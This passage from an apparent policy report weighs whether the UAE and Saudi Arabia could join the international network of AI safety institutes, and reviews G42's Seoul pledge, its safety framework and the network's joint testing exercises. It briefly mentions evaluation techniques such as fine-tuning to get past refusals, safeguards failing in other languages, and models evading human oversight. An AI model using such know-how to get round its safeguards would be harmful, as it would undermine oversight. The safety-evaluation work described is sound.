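But founding members did not need a dedicated AI safety institute. CSIS reported that Australia had been as vague as Kenya about whether it would set one up. Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre set up in 2022. The Centre for Future Generations found that the European Commission gave the EU AI Office the duties of a safety institute only when the network was announced, although the office existed mainly to carry out the EU's AI Act. The September invitation also allowed for an "equivalent government-backed scientific office".

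Under that wording, Saudi Arabia could have put forward SDAIA, and the UAE could have put forward TII. Both bodies have their own AI models, which would have made them slightly awkward members of a network of testers, but a separate unit could have resolved that. The lack of an institute probably made the two countries easier to overlook, but it is a poor explanation for their exclusion because Kenya joined without one.

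### Security and China

American officials worried in these years that advanced US technology might reach China through the Gulf. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to dozens more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. G42 was a particular concern because of its past dealings with Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The Commerce Department, which controlled chip exports to the Gulf, also housed the US AI Safety Institute and organised the network's launch.

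This worry could extend to the network. Adan and colleagues argued that institutes might not want to share capability elicitation techniques, since others could use them to build more powerful systems. They also listed weaker cybersecurity and reluctance to work with perceived rivals among the difficulties of expansion, though their example of a rival was China, not the UAE.

The most useful evidence is a statement on AI that the United States and the UAE issued on 23 September 2024, five days after the United States announced the ten members. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed was in Washington that day, on what the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024) calls the first visit there by a president of the UAE. The AI statement, published by the White House as *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024),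 came from the two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who also chaired G42. They promised to support "efficient licensing" for secure AI infrastructure and to facilitate the "protection of advanced technologies". They also planned a memorandum of understanding on AI between the two governments, but their statement does not mention the network.

This could support the security explanation. Licensing and technology protection were still under negotiation, security officials were in charge, and Washington might not have wanted to share testing methods until it had settled those matters. But the statement also shows that Washington was willing to work with the UAE on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, including common standards. Washington could simply have preferred to deal with the UAE directly, and the UAE may have preferred that too, since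 it wanted chips and the network had none to offer.

The network's early work also makes it less likely that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were vetoed on security grounds. Its members began with synthetic content, principles for risk assessment and a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model anyone could download. This work would have given an Emirati or Saudi laboratory little worth protecting from China. Security would have been a better reason for caution if the founders expected to move on to testing for cyberattack or biological weapons risks, which the US and UK institutes were already doing on their own.

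The evidence that security concerns kept Saudi Arabia out is weaker. The chip rule applied to the kingdom as well, but the September statement and the concern about G42 were both about the UAE. Security worries probably helped make the Gulf states seem less "like-minded" in 2023, and after that the original list largely determined the membership. No document links the chip controls to the choice of members, so this is an inference from the timing and from one department's handling of both.

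## What joining appears to require

The network does not appear to have published any rule for admitting members. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting in November 2024, Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible to join or for making other decisions. They saw it as a gathering of separate bodies, not yet an organization in its own right. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, urged members to use the meeting to agree on "clear criteria and terms for membership". The members may have agreed on some, but they did not publish them.

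When the network relaunched in December 2025, the UK government announced the new name and its own role as coordinator, but gave no rule or route for joining. The two accounts of the network's work that AISI published in 2026 list the ten members without explaining how others could join. The members may have an internal rule, or they may not have needed one, because nobody has joined since the network first launched. All ten members joined as founders, so their admission may not show how the network would treat a later applicant.

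### Four candidate requirements

The founding documents and the choice of founders suggest four things a government might need:

1. an AI safety institute, or another office with a government mandate to do similar work
2. enough technical capacity in that body to contribute to the network's work
3. political trust, meaning that the existing members are willing to work with that government on testing AI
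4. an invitation, or the members' consent to a request

A requirement is necessary if no government can join without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough to join. The table applies the four requirements to the hardest cases. The entries on capacity and trust are judgements, because nobody has published a measure of either.

| Government | Institute or office | Technical capacity | Political trust | Known invitation | Member in July 2026 |
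|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, at the launch | Not committed to an institute | Little public evidence | Apparently | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, at the launch | Not committed to an institute | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany and Italy | Little announced in 2024 | Probably | Yes | Not separately | Only through the EU |
| India | Institute announced in January 2025 | Some | Probably | No | No |
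| China | Several bodies doing similar work | Yes | Not from the United States | No | No |

### An institute

Founders did not strictly need an institute, since Kenya and Australia both joined before committing to one. They only needed someone to send. Having a representative may well be necessary, but almost any government could meet that requirement by designating an existing office, roughly as Singapore did. The founders' bodies also had very different powers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out. For instance, the EU AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act, while the UK institute has no regulatory powers.

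Having an institute isn't sufficient either, as India's case shows. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). That November, a committee formed by the IT ministry recommended in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that the institute represent India in the network, and referred to "India's participation" in it as if that had already begun or soon would. By March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as at work. India was still not on the list that July, 18 months after the announcement.

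India may not be a member because it never applied; a committee's recommendation is not an application. It may also have applied and still be waiting, or the members may have turned it down. The members may doubt that India's institute has a strong technical team of its own. The institute works on a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities and companies take up projects around a small centre, and its early themes included watermarking and deepfake detection as well as stress testing. The committee also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources, which suggests that it may not have had them.

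India is probably not the only country in this position. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes a second wave of institutes emerging in countries including Brazil and Israel, neither of which is a member of the network.

### Technical capacity

According to CSIS, most members' institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million in 2024, and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical. The UK's budget was far larger, at about £50 million. These figures are a rough guide to the institutes' capacity, not requirements for joining the network. Kenya was a member but did not yet have an institute.

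CSIS suggested that the United States, the UK and Singapore could take on more of the work at first, while Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. So members did not need high capacity at the launch, and presumably it was enough to have someone who could follow the technical discussion.

China's absence from the network shows that capacity is not enough to join. Adan and colleagues point to the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute that developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. The lab also made a safety benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological and chemical weapons. A Chinese ministry's think tank also evaluates models. That is far more testing experience than Kenya was known to have in 2024.

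### Political trust

China is also the best evidence that political trust is necessary. It has the capacity and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but Adan and colleagues note that the United States had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI.

It is hard to test this requirement on other countries without circular reasoning. If the only evidence that members trusted Kenya is that they let it in, trust will always seem necessary. Germany and Italy had belonged to the small testing group since Bletchley, which is separate evidence that the other governments trusted them. Neither got its own seat, though both can take part through the EU, so trust is not sufficient for a separate seat.

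The most recent sign that politics still matters is NIST's February 2026 announcement that American participation in the network aims to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A member with that aim would probably consider an applicant's politics and foreign ties, even though the aim is not a rule of admission.

### An invitation

The United States invited all ten founders to San Francisco. Joining a group almost by definition takes an invitation, or at least the group's consent, so a government can meet the other three requirements and still have no right to a seat.

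It is unclear who can now issue an invitation. The UK coordinates the network, so a government that wanted to join would presumably approach the UK government. CSIS found in 2024 that, by default, the network decided by consensus or let members opt in to particular decisions. If admissions still need consensus, one member could block an applicant.

Joining therefore probably requires a designated government body, political trust and the members' consent. Only consent could be sufficient on its own. India is not a member, although it seems to meet the first two requirements. Members had planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which at least suggests that they were comfortable working there. If India asked to join and did not get in, then an institute, some capacity and reasonable relations are not enough even together. If it never asked, its absence is weak evidence about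 the requirements.

### Who could represent the UAE?

The UAE could put forward at least three bodies. The National AI Test and Validation Lab is the most natural choice because it is the only one of them that does not build models.

The lab serves government bodies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*. That makes it a third-party evaluator, the kind of organisation the network wrote its July 2026 guidance for.

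Members could object that the lab is mainly a security and certification service. Its mark is meant to assure regulators, operators and citizens that a system is secure, according to TradeArabia. A mark shows only whether a system passed, while the network's members want evaluators to explain their methods, let others repeat the test and estimate the uncertainty of the result. The lab might do all of this, but its public announcements don't show that it does.

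However, a focus on security should not disqualify the lab. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a mandate to help measure and improve the security of AI systems, and the British member is called the AI Security Institute. Enforcing rules should not disqualify the lab either, since the EU AI Office does that too.

A better objection is that the lab may not employ researchers who can design good tests. It uses Cisco's AI Defense platform and Open Innovation AI's own software to automate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Running these tools is useful, but the network's members are trying to work out how to design good tests, and they would want to know whether the lab's staff can do that. The Cyber Security Council could answer by publishing a few evaluations with their methods.

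TII clearly has AI researchers, and a government research organisation would not be unusual as a member, since South Korea's institute is part of one. But TII also makes the Falcon models, so members might not want to share elicitation techniques with it. The same concern would apply to MBZUAI, which makes the K2 models. It would help to have a separate testing unit with its own staff and rules on what it could pass on, or the new institute that a Dubai government school proposed in 2025.

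### Who could represent Saudi Arabia?

SDAIA is the obvious choice. Since its model development team moved to Humain, it has less of a conflict of interest than TII.

It is less clear that SDAIA could contribute to technical work on evaluation. CSIS found nine functions among the founding members, including publishing guidance, which SDAIA has done with its risk framework, and testing models, for which it has not announced a unit. Its former model developers would have been obvious candidates to staff one, but many presumably now work for Humain.

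Members might also worry that SDAIA, which published the flattering ranking of Saudi model-building, promotes the industry it would be testing. But the EU AI Office both regulates AI and promotes innovation, so this concern would justify safeguards rather than a refusal to admit Saudi Arabia.

Both countries should have enough money. Hiring 20 or 30 people who are good at evaluating advanced models would be harder, because the leading laboratories and the existing institutes want the same people.

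### Would politics be the real obstacle?

Political acceptability to existing members may be a requirement, though no member is known to have objected to either country. NIST does not mention the Gulf in its statement about authoritarian influence and is probably referring mainly to China. But the statement's literal wording could apply to both Gulf monarchies, and an American official who opposed their membership could cite it.

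Ties to Chinese companies would give such an official a more practical argument. Saudi Arabia could now find it harder to answer than the UAE, since Humain developed its newest model with the Chinese company MiniMax, whereas G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A member might ask what would stop a testing method from reaching MiniMax through SDAIA and Humain. SDAIA and Humain are separate organisations, which partly answers this, but both are close to the Saudi state.

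The two governments could reply that the network has never applied a consistent political test. Singapore has been a member from the start, and in 2024 the United States promised to cooperate with the UAE on trustworthy AI. They could also offer to take part only in work that leads to published guidance. Members would then lose little if a method leaked, because they would have planned to release it anyway.

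### Proposals for admitting more countries

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership, so that the network could include more countries without giving all of them the same access.

| Tier | Who would qualify | What they would get | What they would contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | A vote, leadership of working groups and all shared resources | Work across all activities, and help running the network |
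| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Places in working groups and some resources, but no vote | Work in those groups, and relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Places in particular projects and some resources | Expert advice |

They also saw associate membership as a way to include countries that do serious safety work but have weak cybersecurity or difficult relations with core members. They did not assign the UAE to a tier, but it would probably be an associate, either because its testing lab is new or because some members doubt its security. Saudi Arabia could also be an associate, or an observer until it has a testing team.

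The case for including the UAE is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, when the country was considered close to the frontier. The UAE still builds large models, but K2 Horizon's results give members less reason to think that its absence means they are missing tests of some of the world's most capable systems.

The observer tier would also let members work with an organisation without admitting its government. For China, Adan and colleagues suggested individual researchers, a university centre or the Shanghai AI Lab. MBZUAI would be a good equivalent in the UAE, especially because its newest models are fully open. Adan and colleagues also suggested that companies should at least comply with the Seoul pledges before becoming observers. G42 has made those pledges, but Humain has not.

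CSIS proposed a simpler test. A prospective member would have to show that it could contribute meaningfully, for instance through a minimum level of expertise and capacity. CSIS did not specify the minimum. Countries below it could work with the network through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. Saudi Arabia is a member of the G20.

A minimum standard would be fairer than an unexplained list of members because governments would know what to build. But it could look unfair if it applied only to newcomers, since Kenya, already a member, might not have met it in 2024. It also would not settle the political question. CSIS warned that even countries with values close to the members' might lack expertise, but it did not say what should happen when a country has the expertise and members distrust it.

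*Safer together* focuses on who would run admissions, and proposes a secretariat that would also manage meetings and research plans. A single country could host it, members could take turns hosting it, or an organisation such as the UN or the OECD could run it. The UK's role as coordinator resembles the first option, although the UK has not announced any power over admissions. The UN would probably suit the UAE and Saudi Arabia best, since both are UN members and neither belongs to the OECD.

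*Safer together*, like Adan and colleagues, also suggests that regional bodies could represent several countries, as the EU does. The Gulf Cooperation Council, which includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, is an obvious candidate. But it doesn't appear to have anything like the EU AI Office, and the two governments, which compete to lead the region in AI, might not want to share a seat.

The network has not publicly adopted any of these proposals. AISI's July 2026 list has no tiers, associates or observers.

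### How large should the network be?

Supporters of a larger network point out that AI risks cross borders. A model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack can do damage in any country. However, this is mainly a reason for every country to have access to good tests, and not every country needs to help write them. Adan and colleagues, who make the argument about cross-border risks, also think it could be wasteful for each country to create an institute just to join.

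Consistency is a better argument for joining. If countries test models in different ways, a developer may have to prove several times that the same product is safe, which CSIS warns can be prohibitively expensive. *Safer together* suggests that members could eventually recognise each other's evaluations, so that one test would count across the network. The UAE already has a national certification mark, and a developer that has passed a member's tests may have to pass the Abu Dhabi lab's as well. The lab could reduce this duplication from outside the network by following the published guidance, but it would have no say in that guidance, even if it suited the lab's work badly.

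New members could also bring money, staff and legitimacy. The Gulf states could certainly bring money, but they would do less than India or Brazil to answer the complaint that rich countries dominate AI safety. That complaint was part of the background to a New Delhi summit session on how developing economies could shape safety standards together, which Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes. New members also take up the time of a small number of experts, at least at first, and extra funding does not immediately produce more experts.

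The usual argument for keeping the network small is that ten members can agree on guidance more quickly than 30, especially if they work by consensus. A large group may also settle for whatever nobody opposes. Working groups would solve much of these problems. Adan and colleagues suggest that small sets of members take on particular projects, which would let the network grow without involving everyone in every decision.

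Secrecy is a stronger reason for caution, since some evaluations reveal how to make a model help with a cyberattack or a weapon. But members can limit such work to pairs or small groups that already trust each other, and Adan and colleagues advised against sharing companies' unreleased models across the whole network even among its original ten members. These limits would make adding an eleventh member less risky, but they would also make membership less useful to the newcomer, since the most useful exchanges might still happen in smaller groups that exclude it.

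Membership tiers could ease both concerns, but they might create a diplomatic problem, because a government may prefer staying outside an informal group to having a lower formal status than Kenya. The UAE, which is due to host the AI summit in 2028, could well feel that way. A joint project with a fixed end date would avoid the question of rank. Arabic would be a sensible subject, because the members agreed in February 2026 that safeguards may work differently across languages, and none of the ten has Arabic as an official language. The Abu Dhabi lab or SDAIA could contribute test material and native speakers, and if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

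## What G42's Seoul pledge does and does not commit to

The UAE is outside the network, but two Abu Dhabi developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), made public promises about frontier AI at the Seoul summit in May 2024. G42 has published the safety framework it promised, but TII had not published one by December 2025. The pledge commits G42 to hold back a model whose risks it cannot control, but G42 judges which models are that risky. The pledge also gives the UAE government no access to other countries' tests.

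### Who signed

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government named G42 and TII among the 16 signatories. Four more companies joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the American developer Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025). The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no additions since then.

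None of the 20 signatories is Saudi. MiniMax later developed humain-m3 with Humain, but MiniMax's signature does not bind Humain. MiniMax had not published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### The eight undertakings

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The signatories promised to:

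1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them
3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds
4. follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it
5. keep improving their ability to do all this
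6. assign people and resources to it
7. tell the public how they are carrying it out, and share more sensitive details with trusted parties such as their home governments
8. explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, "if at all"

They also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

The fourth undertaking is the most demanding, since it could require a company to give up a product. But the pledge covers only frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and G42 could reasonably argue that it has never built one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes G42's framework in a passage on companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models. If G42 has never built such a model, publishing the framework may be the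 only specific thing the pledge has required of it so far.

A company could comply with the eighth undertaking by stating that it gives outsiders no access to its models. Signatories are asked to consider the results of outside evaluations, and they affirmed external red-teaming as good practice, but they didn't promise any particular evaluator access to a model.

Even a promise of access may not be kept. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department about making commitments mandatory, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

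The UAE government did not sign the pledge, but it has a role in it as the home government of G42 and TII, which are headquartered there. Under the pledge, companies should consider their home governments' evaluations, seek their input on thresholds where appropriate, and align those thresholds with relevant international agreements that the governments have joined. The UAE could therefore have pressed G42 and TII for test results since 2024, though it has no duty to do so, and it could now appoint the Abu Dhabi testing lab to receive the results.

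### G42's framework

G42 announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. In its announcement, G42 credited METR and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, with helping to develop the framework.

The framework covers two dangers. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons that are much more damaging. It crosses the cybersecurity threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42's announcement also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but its summary of the framework lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". The framework therefore leaves out one of the two severe risks that the UAE's ministers had recognised at Seoul,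 which is that models might evade human oversight.

Neither threshold includes a number. The biological threshold is still fairly usable, because an evaluator could give novices the model and see how far they get. The cybersecurity threshold is harder to apply, since G42 would have to decide what counts as "powerful" and "critical". Under the Seoul text, companies should set thresholds that let someone assess whether they have been breached.

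G42 first tests a model on public and in-house benchmarks relevant to the danger. If the model scores below another organisation's model on the public benchmarks, and an evaluation has found that other model to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. If this first stage cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 evaluates the model more deeply, using capability elicitation, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and tools, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

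This presumption is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save effort, but it makes G42 dependent on other organisations' evaluations, and the comparison will become less useful as leading models get closer to the thresholds. METR notes that OpenAI had found versions of its deep research system, before safeguards were added, "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Scoring below such a model would offer little reassurance.

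The framework also doesn't commit G42 to testing models in the languages they are made for. It says only that a model made for a language such as Arabic or Hindi "may" be tested in it. A commitment would have been more useful, because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Arabic, and G42 is better placed than most signatories to check for this.

Each model gets a level from 1 to 4 for protection against misuse and another for protection against theft. The table combines METR's quotations with G42's summary.

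| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open release is possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Theft by a malicious person or group is highly unlikely |
| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted attempts with state support |
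| 4 | Resists concerted attempts with state support | Resists concerted attempts with state support |

The top two levels of theft protection have almost the same goal, so it is unclear what G42 would add at level 4. The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters more at present. Once G42 releases a model's weights openly, anyone can copy them, so an open model cannot meet level 2. G42 says it will define more advanced thresholds, with protections such as level 3, once a model reaches one of the two current thresholds. This implies that the current thresholds call for level 2, and that G42 should not openly release a model that crosses either of them.

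G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required protection against theft. The pause rule is strong, but the deployment rule is weaker than the Seoul text, under which a company would not deploy such a model at all. A "restricted" deployment could still mean a release to selected customers.

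### Who oversees it?

A Frontier AI Governance Board applies the framework. According to METR, its four members all work for G42: the general counsel, the technology risk chief and two responsible AI executives. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board. The board investigates possible breaches and takes serious ones to G42's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework.

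Outsiders have a smaller role. The National reports that external safety experts contribute to G42's internal risk analysis. The framework also provides for an annual external review of its own adequacy, which a reviewer could complete without seeing a model. In its announcement, G42 went further and promised annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", which would mean checking what the company did. None of the passages that METR quotes commits G42 to letting an outside body test its models before release.

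G42 also promised annual transparency reports, the first of which would have been due around February 2026. In May 2026, the framework's download page had neither a report nor a revised framework.

### How it compares with other frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks that signatories had published. They scored each from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

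| Area | G42 | Anthropic | Median of the 12 | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 24% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

G42 ranked third mostly because of its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. In the other three areas it was within three points of the median. It explained better than most why it had left some risks out, but like every other company, it had no real process for discovering new kinds of risk.

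The ranking may favour G42, because all its authors did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They disclosed this and published their reasons for each score, so readers can check them, but people who help write a document probably tend to include what they consider important. METR's comparison has a similar problem. METR had also advised G42, and it found all nine elements it was looking for in G42's framework, as it did in only five others.

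The other reason is that Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did. A company that ignored its own detailed framework would still score well. Google DeepMind ranked below G42 here but publishes far more about its models, and Stelling and colleagues note that broader assessments rate it above Meta for reasons like that. G42's score is good evidence that it took writing its framework seriously, but very little evidence about its testing.

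The leading companies have not solved these problems in their frameworks either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". Even the fuller ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. G42's thresholds have no numbers and its board is entirely internal, so at least part of this criticism applies to it too.

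### The Technology Innovation Institute

METR and Stelling et al. both list TII among six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025, about ten months after the deadline. The others were 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. TII does not appear to have published one since.

Missing the deadline was common. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as failing to publish a frontier safety framework. The difference from METR's count is probably IBM and Samsung, which METR lists separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI on its own devices.

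TII could argue that its Falcon models are too small to be frontier AI. This is quite plausible for a model with seven billion parameters, and it would excuse TII from most of the undertakings. It is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing, because G42 and Magic wrote frameworks that explain what they would do if their models got closer to the frontier. METR also offers a sample framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, which TII could have adapted with little effort.

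TII's silence is also more awkward for the UAE than G42's would have been, because TII is the signatory closer to the state.

### K2 Think V2 as a test

K2 Think V2 is the best recent model for testing G42's pledge. G42, Cerebras and MBZUAI announced it together in January 2026, almost a year after G42 published its framework. Under the framework's timetable, G42 was due to set up its governance and define dangerous capabilities within the first six months, and expand red-teaming in the next six.

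MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports results from a range of safety benchmarks and from red-teaming on issues specific to regions and cultures. The model had a safety rate of about 97 to 98% in three of four broad areas, including violent content and misinformation. In the fourth, which covers privacy, personal data and physical safety, it scored 83%. The team rated that risk "Critical" but still released the model. The model also refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, a large improvement on earlier versions.

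MBZUAI deserves credit for reporting a "Critical" rating. But the published results mostly show how often the model behaves safely when someone asks for something harmful, while G42's framework is about what the model is able to do. That ability matters especially for an open model, because a user who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The 89.5% figure also does not show whether the exploits in the other cases would have worked.

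Neither MBZUAI's announcement nor the model card, *K2 Think V2* from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), mentions G42's framework or whether the model is below its thresholds. G42 may have checked privately. If it did, it must have concluded that the model needed only level 1 protection against theft, because the weights are open.

That conclusion would probably have been right. The model scored 33% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. MBZUAI also said it had not yet trained the model to use tools, which limits how much of a cyberattack the model could carry out unaided. G42 could have published the comparison in a paragraph, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the company applied its framework at all.

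It is also unclear whose model it is. The MBZUAI press release lists G42 first, but MBZUAI's own team presented the model as the institute's work in its announcement. MBZUAI never signed the Seoul pledge, and G42's framework covers G42's models. G42 could say it was a partner in the launch, not the developer. But the two organizations are close. When they launched the first K2 Think in September 2025, MBZUAI described G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as a member of the university's board.

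Whether the Seoul pledge covers MBZUAI's models will matter more as they improve. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) credits K2 Horizon to IFM, and it is unclear whether G42 had any part in it. If G42 was not a developer, the pledge does not cover the UAE's largest open model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 47, 30 points above its predecessor, with relatively strong results on agentic tasks. A jump that large is a good reason to repeat any check on cybersecurity. Xing reports that MBZUAI also released its software for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, which makes it easier for others to develop the model further.

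### Can a company's pledge stand in for membership?

A pledge and membership of the network do different jobs.

| | Company's Seoul pledge | State's membership of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes on the work? | The company, for its own frontier models | A government, through a technical body |
| Who checks it? | Mainly the company; outsiders can read what it publishes | Members can compare methods in joint exercises, but there is no public inspection system |
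| Who receives results? | The public, and the home government where appropriate | Members that take part, and the public when they publish |
| Do testing methods flow back? | No government has to provide any | Members take part in exercises and help write guidance |

The pledge is stronger than membership of the network in one respect, because G42 can stop the release of its own model and has said when it would. Membership does not require any company to stop anything, so if the UAE joined, G42 and MBZUAI would have no new duties unless the government created some. For someone mainly worried that a Gulf developer might release a dangerous model, a good company framework may matter more than membership.

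But G42 also decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. The UAE government could act as a check, but it is not very independent of G42, whose chairman in 2024 was also the country's national security adviser. By the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the EU and California had made rules that refer to companies' safety frameworks, and California could fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues do not mention a similar rule in the UAE.

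The pledge also does little to connect the UAE with other governments. Naver, a South Korean signatory, scored only 10% for its framework, less than half of G42's score. But South Korea belongs to the network, so it can draw on any confidential results Naver shares with it when it discusses testing methods with other members. If G42 shares such results with the UAE, they go to a government outside the network.

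The UAE is even less likely to receive testing methods in return. Signatories promised to work towards sharing information and to contribute to good practice, but no government promised to teach them how to test. G42 learned from METR and SaferAI while writing its framework, but this helped one company and gave the UAE government no testing team and no say in the network's guidance.

Saudi Arabia has no pledge to substitute for membership. Humain could write a framework without joining anything, and the planned release of humain-m3's weights would be a good occasion. It could explain which dangerous capabilities it had tested for, since it cannot withdraw the weights once they are released.

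The UAE could get more out of the pledge than it has. Under the first undertaking, companies should consider evaluations by their home governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The UAE could name a member institute, such as the UK's AISI, as such a body and ask G42 to give the institute a model before release. AISI would have to agree, and it might prefer to spend its time on more capable models. But neither government would need the network's permission, and G42 would get a check that its own board cannot provide.

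## What members share and what they publish

Access to the network's evaluation methods could mean access to written guidance, testing software, test questions, results, full records of what a model did, or the model itself. Members publish their joint guidance and some of their software and test questions. They also publish reports on their joint tests, but most of the records behind those reports seem to have stayed with the institutes that took part. No public evidence suggests that companies' unreleased models circulate through the network.

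Engineers also learn by comparing their work with colleagues, and what they learn this way is harder to publish. The joint testing exercises are the best place to see how this knowledge develops.

### Three joint exercises and a bilateral one

Members completed three exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. Singapore and South Korea then ran a smaller one together and published it in June 2026. The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise for all members.

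| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Nine members, not including the US | The same nine | Singapore and South Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four tested and two used as graders, all unnamed | Three AI agents |
| Tests | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks | 12 workplace and personal tasks |
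| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Not a comparison of languages |
| Arabic | Yes, but only for general knowledge | No | No | No sign of it |

In all of these, the institutes were mainly studying how to test. The scores matter less than the lessons about method, especially since newer models have overtaken the ones tested.

### November 2024: the same model, different scores

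For the first exercise, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met weekly and tested the same open model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes up answers; and MMMLU, a test of general knowledge in many languages. They knew the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but this did not matter because the exercise was a trial of the process.

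On GSM8K, Singapore first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. To find out why the scores differed, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's first score would have looked plausible on its own, but it rose to 96.2% after the corrections.

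The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore and the UK gave it basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. All three scores are valid, because they measure the model's performance under different prompting. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across approaches.

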